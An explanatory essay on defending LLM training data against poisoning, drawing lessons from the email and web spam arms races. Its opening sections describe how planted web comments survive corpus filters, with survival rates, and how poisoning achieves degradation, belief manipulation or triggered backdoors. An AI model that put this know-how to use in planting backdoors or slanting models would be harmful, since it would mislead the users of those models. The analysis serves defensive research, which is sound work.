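# What the Spam and Malware Arms Races Predict for Defending Training Data Against Poisoning

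## What is data poisoning, and what would a stable advantage over it look like?

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. It matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their training corpus (the collection of documents they learn from) is too large for any team of people to read. Much of that text comes from the open web, where anyone can write.

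Companies that run email services, search engines and antivirus software have faced a comparable problem for decades, because they too must accept material from strangers, some of whom are hostile. Their experience is evidence about whether defenders of training data can gain a lasting advantage over attackers.

### From web page to training corpus

Suppose a small gardening blog has an article about pruning roses, with a comment section underneath. The page's path into a model's training data begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of such copies. Outsiders have the most freedom at this stage. The blog's owner can write anything, and a stranger can leave a comment. If the owner lets the domain lapse, somebody else can buy it and replace the article. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues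 (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that some datasets consist only of a list of web addresses, so a buyer of the right domains can change what later users download. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), attackers may also use search engine optimization, which makes pages rank higher in search results, to bring crawlers to a manipulated page.

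Extraction software then strips out menus, headers and advertising and keeps the main text. Rule-based filters discard pages with too few words, too many symbols or too many repeated lines. Many pipelines also use a blocklist. The one in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) blocks known malicious domains, much as a mail server refuses messages from known spammers. A quality classifier, usually a small model trained on examples of good and bad text, scores what remains. Deduplication software removes exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint of each text, and near-copies by measuring overlap in wording or, in some pipelines, meaning. The order and thresholds vary, but *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous.

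*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the count at each step for an English corpus that the Chinese company Meituan built from twelve years of Common Crawl.

| Step | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 184.9 |
| Removal of exact duplicates | 41.4 |
| Blocklist of web addresses | 39.1 |
| Rule-based filters | 34.2 |
| Quality model | 23.2 |
| Removal of near-duplicates by wording | 7.97 |
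| Removal of near-duplicates by meaning | 6.42 |

About 3.5% of the raw documents reach the last row, and a final round of sampling removes more. Most of these losses have nothing to do with malice, so a planted page may have a better chance of surviving than that figure suggests. The largest cut removes copies. Li and colleagues found that the quality model rejected pages mainly for formatting defects, such as garbled text and broken sentences, and not for factual errors. A well-written page that makes a false claim about roses would have none of these defects.

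Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured the odds for one route, the comment section. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and detected comments on 3.4% of them. Working on saved copies, so as not to touch live sites, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of these. Of the pages that carried them, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed a language filter, and 47.1% of the rest passed the quality classifier. Removal of duplicates made no difference. The product of the five figures is the inclusion probability, the chance that a planted item ends up in the final training corpus:

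0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the public corpus whose filters the experiment used. The 0.13% figure applies to a page drawn at random from the crawl. If an attacker targets only pages with comment sections, the chance rises to about 4%. The estimate rests on a single pipeline, and some sites may block automated comments in ways that a saved copy does not show, so the true figure could be lower.

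The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their natural comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters score whole documents and were not designed to find a hostile paragraph inside an otherwise innocent document. Automated advertisements also put a stranger's words on other people's pages, but this route fails because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

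A poisoned page that gets past the filters for one dataset may also end up in later datasets built from it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combined four public sources to train a small model, relying on the original publishers' quality filters and adding only a few light ones, so it also took in whatever those publishers had missed.

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning, the model trains on the finished corpus. The company Reflection trained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It repeated the best-rated English web pages up to about twice, so the model could train twice on a planted page with a high quality score.

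Fine-tuning follows, in shorter stages that shape the model's behaviour with example answers, human ratings and practice tasks. Developers may collect instructions and ratings from large numbers of people, as Vassilev and colleagues note, and any of those people could submit bad ones. In *Data Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) call it passive manipulation when someone leaves corrupted data on the web for a crawler to find, such as a comment under the rose article, and active manipulation when someone sends it straight to whoever compiles the dataset, such as a false rating. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that the same poisoning attempt has different implications in pretraining data and in a set of instructions, and they treat each stage as a separate security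 boundary.

### What poisoners want

The crudest aim of data poisoning is to make a model worse. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested denial-of-service poisoning, which makes a model's output useless, and found that the effect could persist. A harmless example would be poisoning a model so that it answers every question about roses with random letters.

Belief manipulation makes a model favour a claim, product or viewpoint. Graf and colleagues planted short exchanges that praised Citroën over Renault for qualities such as comfort and reliability, then checked which brand the trained model favoured in new comparisons. The attack uses no trigger, so the slant can affect the answers any user gets.

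A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) the trigger was the name "James Bond". After fine-tuning on the poisoned examples, models misjudged the sentiment of negative texts that mentioned him.

These categories overlap. Nonsense that appears only after a certain phrase, for example, is both degradation and a backdoor. Some kinds of poisoning are much easier for a developer to notice than others. Vassilev and colleagues observe that general degradation usually shows up in routine performance measurements. A backdoor may produce no symptom until someone uses the trigger, and a mild preference for Citroën can look like an ordinary opinion.

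The attacker's aim also affects how much of the poison survives processing. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, rewriting removed the signal from denial-of-service strings but preserved roughly two thirds of the belief claims.

### Evasion and poisoning

Email spammers want to send advertisements or scams to as many people as possible, at almost no cost per message. Mailbox providers such as Google and Yahoo defend against them. Web spammers create pages or links to gain an undeserved place in search results, because visitors bring sales and advertising income. Search engines try to stop them. Malware writers want their malicious software to run on other people's machines so that they can steal data, demand a ransom or launch further attacks. Antivirus makers defend against them, and for a long time relied mainly on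 signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious programs.

All these defenders use filters, which an attacker can beat by evasion or by poisoning. Evasion gets a message past a filter without changing the filter, as when a spammer misspells the telltale words. Poisoning changes the filter itself by corrupting the data it learns from. If a filter learns from a "not spam" button, for example, a spammer can open a thousand accounts, mail spam to them and vote each message legitimate, as spammers did at Yahoo. The false votes make the filter more likely to pass the spammer's future messages. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by timing, with evasion targeting a system after deployment and poisoning targeting its training. When a filter retrains every day, one attack can follow the other within hours.

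A planted page must evade the corpus filters before it can poison a language model. The developer therefore has two chances to stop the attack, first by rejecting the page and then by training the model so that the page has little effect. Filtering is a weaker defense when the filters are public, because an attacker can run them on a draft before posting it.

### How to score a filter

Recall is the share of bad items that a filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of good items that it rejects. If a filter receives 100 spam messages and 400 legitimate ones, and rejects 95 of the spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones, its recall is 95% and its false positive rate is 0.5%. A stricter threshold usually raises both.

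The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a filter for scanned pages on which the text-recognition software got stuck repeating text. The filter catches 92.0% of these pages and wrongly flags 0.06% of clean ones. If a poison filter had the same rates and ran on a million documents, 100 of them planted, it would catch 92, miss 8 and throw out about 600 good documents. About 87% of the documents it threw out would be good.

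In email that could be a serious fault, because one of the 600 might be a job offer. A developer who already discards most of the crawl can lose 600 pages in a million without noticing. This tolerance helps defenders of training data, but only to a degree, because filters remove some kinds of pages more than others. Li and colleagues calculated that conventional rule thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion documents, compared with the 34.2 billion kept by their own rules, and that the conventional rules were especially likely to remove pages full of formulas.

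The 8 misses are the greater worry, since Graf and colleagues cite experiments in which about 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. The 92% recall is also a generous figure for Reflection's filter, and weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker, because nobody was trying to get repetitive pages past it.

### Three tests of a stable advantage

Defenders have a stable advantage when harm stays low and defence stays affordable even as attackers keep adapting. A defence must pass three tests to provide that advantage.

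A stable advantage requires harm to stay bounded, and high recall alone does not ensure that. If attackers send *V* bad items and the filter has recall *r*, then *V* × (1 − *r*) get through. At 95% recall, 5 of 100 spam messages reach the inbox. If the spammers send 1,000, the filter needs 99.5% recall to keep that number at 5. For training data, the number of poisoned documents that get through is only a proxy for harm, because the harm comes from what the model does after training on them.

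For a defender's advantage to be stable, the cost of defence per user or per document must not keep rising. Total spending can grow with the number of mailboxes or the size of the corpus without the defender losing, but spending that rises every year for the same mailbox is a sign of losing. The cost should include good material lost to false positives, as well as computing and staff.

The defence also has to work against attackers who know about it. Many published defences have failed this test. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences against evasion that looked sound under weak attacks and fell to stronger ones. In one study, researchers got past 13 defences by designing their attacks around each one. Secrecy can delay attackers, but a defence that depends on it lasts only until someone works out the rule.

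Defenders can pass all of the tests by containing attacks, even if attackers never give up. For example, a mail provider has a stable advantage if it blocks nearly all spam year after year, at a steady cost per mailbox and with widely understood methods, even if spammers never stop sending it.

### Why the comparison might hold, and why it might not

Data poisoning partly grew out of these older contests. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known poisoning attacks targeted systems that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008. Graf and colleagues model an attacker who posts comments with automated tools, as comment spammers do, and they compare the setting to networks of fake social media accounts under one controller. The economics also look similar, because in each case the defender takes in far more material than people could inspect, and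 the attacker can produce more of it cheaply.

A spammer can mail a test message to their own account and learn within minutes whether it arrived. Someone who plants a page to poison training data may wait months for a model to appear, and even then may struggle to tell whether the page affected its answers. Such slow, uncertain feedback should lengthen the adaptation time, which is how long attackers take to find a working response after a defence appears. It could also delay defenders, who have no equivalent of the millions of users who press a "spam" button.

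Poisoning can also be harder to repair. A mail provider can correct a filter overnight, but Graf and colleagues warn that removing poison introduced in pretraining may require retraining the model from scratch. The damage from spam grows roughly with the number of messages that get through, whereas a backdoor, once learned, is present in every copy of the model.

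## How was email spam contained?

Email providers contained spam mainly by judging the sender of each message. They also filtered messages by content, but spammers could easily rewrite them, and for several years they found ways around each new content filter.

### Filters that read the message

The programmer Paul Graham first filtered his spam with hand-written rules, as he describes in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). Blocking every message that contained the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his good mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, because stricter rules also blocked more good messages. After six months he switched to a Bayesian filter, which calculates from past mail how strongly each word suggests spam.

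Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. For each word, the filter calculated *b* by dividing the number of appearances in spam by the number of spam messages. It calculated *g* the same way for good mail, then doubled it to reduce false alarms. The word's spam probability was then *b* / (*b* + *g*), kept between 0.01 and 0.99. If a word appears 40 times in the spam and 5 times in the good mail, *b* is 0.01 and the doubled *g* is 0.0025, so the probability is 0.8.

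The filter then combines the probabilities of the words in a new message. For three words the formula is:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ / (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃))

In Graham's mail "promotion" had a probability of 0.99, "guarantee" about 0.98 and "prices" about 0.94. A message with those three words scores:

0.912 / (0.912 + 0.000012) ≈ 0.99999

Graham's filter treated anything scoring above 90% as spam, so it easily blocks this message. But the spammer could add "perl", "python" and "tcl", the names of programming languages. These words were common in Graham's good mail and each had a spam probability of 1%, so each one divides the odds of spam by 99. The score is still 99.9% after one added word, but it falls to 89% after two, just under the threshold, and to 7% after three. The sales pitch has not changed, but the formula lets words typical of good mail offset words typical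 of spam. Graham's full version used the fifteen words with the most extreme probabilities, so a blatant advertisement would need more added words to get through.

One advertisement did reach Graham's inbox because it happened to contain those three words. He was not very worried, since most people's filters would have treated the words as neutral and a spammer cannot know every recipient's vocabulary. On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and produced no false positives.

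Misspelling was an easy trick to beat. A filter not yet trained on "vi@gra" can't use it to identify spam, but after a few examples the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because legitimate mail never contains it.

Padding spam with extra words was more serious, especially for a filter that millions of people share. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), trained two such filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, a close relative of Graham's. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets its word weights to separate spam from good mail as accurately as possible. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

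| How the attacker picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public text, with no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| With about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| With about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

The words that got spam past the filters were common in ordinary writing and rare in spam. Random dictionary words did not help, because spammers had already used so many of them that the words looked suspicious. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter when nobody was attacking it, but it was easier to beat for an attacker who could send test messages.

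Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only remedy that worked. Under the strongest attack, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining on a sample that included padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. But the test reused the same word lists, so it measured recovery from a known attack. If spammers use new lists, the result depends on whether defenders retrain faster than spammers find new words.

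Spammers also moved their text into pictures, which word filters could not read. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) cites figures from the security company IronPort that put images at 1% of spam in June 2005 and 16% a year later. By the end of 2006 the share was above half. Filter makers responded by using software to read the text in images and by fingerprinting known spam pictures. Spammers then distorted the letters. In February 2007 they tried animations that split the picture into fragments tilted at different angles. They also tried rare fonts. Securelist, a security research site, judged these attempts not very successful. Image spam had almost disappeared by 2008. Better filters probably contributed to the decline, as did file size, since a spammer with a fixed connection can send far fewer image emails than text emails.

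### Blocking the sender

A mail server can use an IP blacklist to reject a message before checking its content. The blacklist records the IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, that have sent spam. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley report in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that IP blacklisting rejected 80% of the mail reaching Yahoo in 2011, so only the remaining 20% needed content checks, which are slower and take more computing power.

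The IP address a message is sent from is much harder to fake than the message's text, including the "From" line, where the sender can type anything. Before accepting any mail, the receiving server sends a reply containing an unpredictable number to the IP address that contacted it, and the sender must acknowledge that number. If the address is false, the reply goes to some other machine and the connection fails. A spammer therefore has to control a machine at each address they use, and needs a new address once that one is blacklisted.

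Spammers got new addresses by using other people's machines. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) notes that providers had widely blocked spammers' own computers by then. On a typical day in June 2004, one blacklist held 1.2 million badly configured machines of one type and 1.4 million of another, many of which could relay spam. Viruses gave spammers more machines. MyDoom infected one customer in 85 at a large British internet provider. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines under one controller, gave spammers a large supply of addresses with no record of abuse.

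Providers responded by keeping a running score for every source. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google counted the spam and legitimate mail from each IP address and domain, using its own filters and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Messages from sources with very low scores went straight to the spam folder. An address with no history was also suspicious. According to an article on the internet-policy site CircleID, the researchers Camp and Liu observed that most machines on the internet send no mail, and that when a new one starts, the chance that it is sending spam is above 95%. Hijacking a clean machine was therefore less useful to a spammer than it might seem.

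Spammers next exploited the good reputation of free services such as Gmail, whose servers were too widely used to block, by opening thousands of accounts there. The services already required new users to pass a CAPTCHA, a test that people can solve but software cannot. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers sent the test images to large numbers of human solvers. Some were paid, and others solved them unwittingly while trying to reach another website. Google also had to filter its outgoing mail, which was harder because it did not always learn how the recipient's provider had classified a message.

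### Proving who sent a message

IP reputation covers the machine that delivered a message but doesn't verify the organisation the message claims to come from, so a scammer can write a bank's name in the "From" line. Three public standards address this. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiver checks the delivering address against that list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver verifies with a key that the domain publishes. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires at least one of those checks to pass for the domain in the visible "From" line, and lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail.

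These standards were of little use while many legitimate senders ignored them. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail, and the number of unauthenticated messages fell by 75%, according to its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Google then announced stricter rules, effective February 2024, for bulk senders, defined as those sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Google's *Email sender guidelines* now require SPF or DKIM from all senders and all three standards from bulk senders. Gmail slows down mail from bulk senders that fail the SPF check, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

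According to tech360.tv, Gmail product manager Neil Kumaran said in October 2024 that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion messages in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Valimail, which sells authentication services, reports in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* that 2.5 million domains adopted authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

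Google's figures show that the rules changed what senders did. They are weaker evidence that the rules reduced spam, because a shop that configures its newsletter properly also reduces the number of unauthenticated messages. The 265 billion messages equal about eighteen days of the unwanted mail that Gmail was blocking in 2023. Spammers can also register a domain and authenticate it correctly. Authentication still helps, because it gives providers a name to which they can attach a reputation and makes that name hard for anyone else to use.

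### Shutting down botnets

Defenders also tried to stop spam at its source. In November 2008, internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several large botnets. According to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), spam fell by 70%, but volume grew by an average of 1.2% a day in early 2009 and was back at its old level by the second half of March, about four months after the shutdown. Google suspected that spammers were now running sturdier botnets below full capacity to avoid exposing another host.

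Spam did not recover in the same way after Microsoft led the shutdown of the Rustock botnet in March 2011. Microsoft's *Spam levels still lower a year after Rustock* (2012) cites estimates by the security company Commtouch of 150 billion spam messages a day before the shutdown and 94 billion a day in the first quarter of 2012. Rustock had sent about 30 billion a day, so its loss explains only about half of the drop.

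The decline had begun well before the shutdown. In Microsoft's own data, the peak came in May 2010. Krebs on Security (2011), a news site about computer crime, reported a sharp drop that began in October 2010, shortly after Spamit closed. Spamit was a Russian programme that paid spammers to promote online pharmacies. Rustock's operators stopped most of their spamming and used the botnet to install spyware instead. The loss of Spamit's payments seems to have reduced spam at least as much as the later shutdown did.

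In July, Krebs on Security (2011) reported estimates from two other companies. Symantec's fell from more than 225 billion spam messages a day in July 2010 to between 25 and 50 billion a year later, and Cisco's fell from 300 billion to 40 billion. Both companies' later figures are well below Commtouch's count for early 2012, so the absolute numbers are not very reliable, but all three companies saw a large fall. Police in several countries had also made arrests. Alex Lanstein, a researcher at the security company FireEye, told Krebs on Security that shutdowns bring temporary relief and that only arrests make it last.

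Some of the spam changed form instead of disappearing. Microsoft describes spammers shifting to smaller, targeted campaigns that try to infect computers, and to "snowshoe" spam, which resembles a newsletter and goes out in smaller numbers to avoid attention. Other spammers opened fake accounts on social networks. Harm therefore fell less than the number of messages did.

### Why charging for email failed

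Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested in 1992 that the sender's computer should solve a small puzzle for every message, an approach called proof-of-work. The puzzle takes seconds or minutes to solve and almost no time to check, so an ordinary user would barely notice it, but a spammer sending millions of messages would run out of computing time.

Laurie and Clayton worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be. They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. Such a machine cost about $1 a day to own and run, and a spammer might want to clear another $1. Advertisers had at times paid 0.1 cents per message, at which price 2,000 messages a day bring in $2. To hold a machine to 2,000 messages, each puzzle must take 43 seconds:

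86,400 seconds in a day / 2,000 messages ≈ 43 seconds

Spammers with botnets do not pay for their computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and a target of one spam message per hundred legitimate ones. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate messages a day, so the target allows 250 million spam messages a day, or 250 per hijacked machine. The puzzle for each message must then take 346 seconds, nearly six minutes.

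The average computer sent about 60 messages a day, excluding mailing lists, which is below either limit, but some people send far more. Using records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that the limits would stop between 0.6% and 1.6% of them from sending their normal daily mail. Measured by the hour, the scheme would inconvenience between 5% and 13% of legitimate users, because many people switch on a computer and send several messages at once, while a hijacked machine can work all day. CircleID reports that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines had made proof-of-work unusable.

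Challenge-response systems required effort from the sender. The recipient's software held each message from a stranger and sent back a request to solve a puzzle or click a link. The software that sent shops' automatic receipts could not respond, so customers lost mail they wanted. Spammers usually forged the "From" line, so many of the requests went to innocent people as more unwanted mail. A determined sender could also pay people to respond, as paid CAPTCHA solvers showed. These systems burdened every honest stranger on the assumption that spammers would bear the same burden, but spammers could pass it to other people.

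### Spam in 2025 and 2026

Spam made up 94% to 95% of all email in March 2009, according to a Google manager in SC Magazine's *Spam back up to pre-McColo levels*. The security company Kaspersky (2026) put the share at 44.99% in 2025. The two companies measure email to different customers, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but spammers have not given up.

Very little of this reaches an inbox. In October 2023 Google said that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of unwanted messages, or nearly 15 billion a day. At exactly 99.9%, about 15 million a day would get through, which is one every five or six months for each of the 2.5 billion Gmail users that tech360.tv reports. The true number is probably higher, because Google can count only the spam that it recognises or that users report, and Taylor and colleagues note that many users seldom or never report spam. The improvement is still large. Laurie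 and Clayton's figures for 2003 and 2004 imply that someone with the best commercial filter and 45 legitimate messages a day saw nearly three spam messages a day.

Recent figures from Russia also point to containment. The provider Pochta Mail had 12% more mail in the third quarter of 2026 but a third less spam, according to CNews' *Аналитика «Почты Mail» за III квартал 2026 г* (2026). CNews' *«Яндекс 360»: почтовые спамеры перешли к точечным атакам вместо массовых рассылок* (2026) reports that its competitor Yandex 360 saw spammers move from mass mailings to small targeted ones in the first half of the year. Microsoft described much the same shift fourteen years earlier.

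Filters remain weakest against targeted fraud. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) tested eleven email security products and found that recent phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money, was difficult to block. The messages looked like ordinary invoices or account notices and came from authenticated or plausible senders. Their links led to pages that could appear harmless to an automated scanner. Kaspersky counted 15% more malicious and potentially unwanted attachments in 2025 than in 2024.

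Spammers have adopted AI quickly. The security company Barracuda, working with university researchers, estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam it detected in April 2025, but only 14% of the messages in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or business partner. Both figures are rough, because software that guesses whether a text is machine-written makes mistakes and the sample excludes messages Barracuda failed to detect. A language model can give every recipient a different, well-written message, which weakens filters that look for repeated wording or clumsy English. It doesn't improve the reputation of the address that sends the message, which may be why spam has not filled inboxes again as it did in 2004.

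### Email and the three tests

Email providers have kept the harm from bulk spam low even as spammers adopted botnets, image spam and now AI writing, and the spam that still gets through wastes a few seconds of most users' time. Providers have not contained the harm from targeted fraud, where one message can empty a company's account. A low miss rate gives much less protection when a single miss can do serious damage. A backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents is closer to targeted fraud than to bulk spam.

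The evidence on cost is indirect because providers publish little about what they spend per mailbox. But Gmail and its rivals have offered free accounts for two decades, which would be hard to explain if the cost of filtering each account kept climbing. Rejecting most mail by address helps keep that cost down, because the check takes little computation and the server never has to process the message.

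Email's defences do best on the last test, whether they work against attackers who know about them. SPF, DKIM and DMARC are published in full. Spammers know that providers score their addresses, but knowing this doesn't get them one with a good score. The content filters depend more on secrecy. Taylor and colleagues explain that Google chose not to sort the spam folder by how suspicious each message looked, because the ranking would have helped spammers who tested their messages on their own accounts.

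One drawback of how spam was contained is that a few companies now run much of the world's email. Reputation works best for a provider that sees an address's behaviour across millions of mailboxes, so smaller organisations had good reason to hand the job to a large one. By 2009 Google was already filtering mail for more than 50,000 businesses. Its size also gave the 2024 rules their force, since few bulk senders can do without access to Gmail users. Someone who sets up an independent mail server today has to follow rules that the large providers wrote, and starts with an address that has no history. If their legitimate mail goes to spam, they and their recipients bear the loss, which isn't counted in the provider's cost per mailbox.

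## Why does web spam keep coming back?

Search engines have fought web spam since the 1990s but have never contained it the way email providers contained bulk mail. Each change to the ranking software pushes many spam pages out of the results, and within months similar pages take their place.

Web spam is the closest precedent for defending training data, because Google and Common Crawl crawl the same open web and both have to judge pages after collecting them. A spam comment under an article or a lapsed domain with a new owner poses the same problem to both. A search engine ranks pages, so a bad page does little harm unless it ranks near the top for some query. But a corpus builder either keeps or discards each page, and a kept page can affect the model even if no person ever visits it.

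### Links as votes

Early search engines relied heavily on the words on a page, so spammers added thousands of popular search terms, often in text that visitors could not see. PageRank, the method on which Google was founded in 1998, uses links as well. A link counts as a vote for the page it points to, and votes from pages that have many votes themselves count for more. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the score *r* of a page *p* as:

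*r*(*p*) = *α* × [sum of *r*(*q*) / *ω*(*q*) over all pages *q* that link to *p*] + (1 − *α*) / *N*

Here *ω*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and *α* is usually 0.85. The last term gives every page a small score, even if no other page links to it.

In a web of four pages, a botanical garden links to a rose blog, and a bogus page made by a spammer links to the spammer's seed shop. Every page starts with a score of 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375. The blog also gets 0.85 × 0.0375 from the garden, for a total of 0.069, and the shop gets the same amount from the bogus page. If the spammer makes 99 more bogus pages that link to the shop, the shop's score rises to about 46 times the blog's. This is called a link farm, and it works because pages are easy to make and each one has its own starting score to pass on.

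TrustRank, by Gyöngyi and colleagues, gives a starting score only to "seed" pages that a person has checked. Trust then spreads along links, because people who make good pages seldom link to bad ones. The method multiplies trust by a factor *α*, which is less than 1, at each link, and a page with several links divides its trust among the pages it links to.

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank, with the garden as seed | TrustRank after a spam comment on the blog |
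|---|---|---|---|
| Botanical garden | 0.038 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Rose blog | 0.069 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Bogus page | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed shop | 0.069 | 0 | 0.108 |

The shop's trust stays at zero however many bogus pages the spammer adds, but the last column shows that one link from the blog can raise it. If the spammer posts that link in a comment and the blog has no other links, the shop ends up almost as trusted as the blog. With ten links on the blog, the shop would get a tenth as much trust. Gyöngyi and colleagues mention unmoderated message boards as one source of such leaks. Another is the "honey pot", a spammer's copy of something useful, such as a software manual, which attracts honest links and passes their value on through hidden links.

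"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" tested its method on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. One author examined 1,250 candidates for the seed set, the trusted sites from which the method starts, and accepted 178, all run by an identifiable institution such as a university, a company or a government body. The sites with the most far-reaching links looked like ideal seeds but were often spam, because spammers had copied an entire public web directory, including its links.

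Gyöngyi and colleagues compared the two rankings by dividing each into 20 groups, from the highest scores to the lowest, and checking a sample by hand. Almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, and in lower groups the share reached 50%. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam. But more than a third of all sites had no incoming links, so trust could not reach them, and an honest new site scored zero along with the link farms. The test also used spam from 2003, when nobody had any reason to get around TrustRank. Spammers have a reason to buy links from trusted sites once a search engine rewards those links.

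### Google's countermeasures

In 2005 Google and other search engines introduced "nofollow", a tag for links that should not count as votes. Blog software could add it to every link in a comment, which would cut the seed shop's trust back to zero. Google's spam policies also require it, or a similar tag, on paid links. That rule depends on the honesty of people with a reason to break it, since a tagged link doesn't improve the buyer's rank.

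Google's Panda update of 2011 lowered the rank of sites with thin or copied text, and its Penguin update of 2012 did the same to sites with bought or artificial links. Since 2018 Google has also used SpamBrain, a machine-learning system that detects spam sites. Google (2022) reported that SpamBrain identified nearly six times more spam sites in 2021 than in 2020. Google (2023) reported another fivefold increase for 2022 and said that more than 99% of visits from its search results were free of spam.

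A thirtyfold rise in detections over two years could mean the detector improved, spam grew, or both. The 99% figure is more useful, though, like Gmail's figure for blocked mail, it covers only spam that Google recognises.

By 2024 spammers were exploiting the good reputation of other people's sites. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced rules against two ways of doing this. In expired domain abuse, someone buys a lapsed domain and uses its old reputation to promote new material, such as casino pages on what used to be a medical site. In site reputation abuse, also known as parasite SEO (search engine optimization), the original owner keeps the site and rents out space on it. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender paying a respected website to publish its reviews.

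A third rule covered "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages to gain rank. It replaced an older rule against automatically generated text and applies to pages written by either people or programs, because Google could no longer always tell which had written a page. In April 2024, after the accompanying ranking changes, Google reported in *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) that users were seeing 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content. The figure comes from Google's own evaluations and includes the effect of work since 2022.

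### A year of product searches

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann et al., 2024) provides the best independent evidence on how long such improvements last. The researchers wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They collected results once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that mostly matches words and nobody has a commercial reason to manipulate.

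They looked for affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader clicks through or buys something. They also sorted the sites that appeared most often into categories, including outright spam.

| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Most frequent sites rated as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
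| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |
| The web collection behind ChatNoir | 2.35% | – |

On average, pages nearer the top of the commercial results had more affiliate links and more repetitive text. Honest reviewers use affiliate links too, but all of the inspected pages with more than 100 of them came from spam sites.

Bevendorff and colleagues considered three possible trends: search engines losing, search engines winning, or a back-and-forth in which each side keeps adjusting. Their data fitted the last one best. The number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy Google results fell sharply after two updates in August and September 2022 and again after one in February 2023, with a small drop after another in April. In the months between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained ground. Bevendorff and colleagues call the effect of Google's updates noticeable but "mostly short-lived".

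Individual spam sites did not last long either. Many vanished after an update, and most of those the team identified were defunct by the end of the year. New ones replaced them, often sites that had started as apparently genuine review pages before switching to mass-produced lists. Low-effort review sites with some real articles survived longer, and some dropped out after an update but later returned.

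Google's results improved somewhat over the year, and Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy results by almost 70% between February and August 2023. But vocabulary became steadily more repetitive in all the search engines' results, so text quality may have fallen even as the most obvious spam declined.

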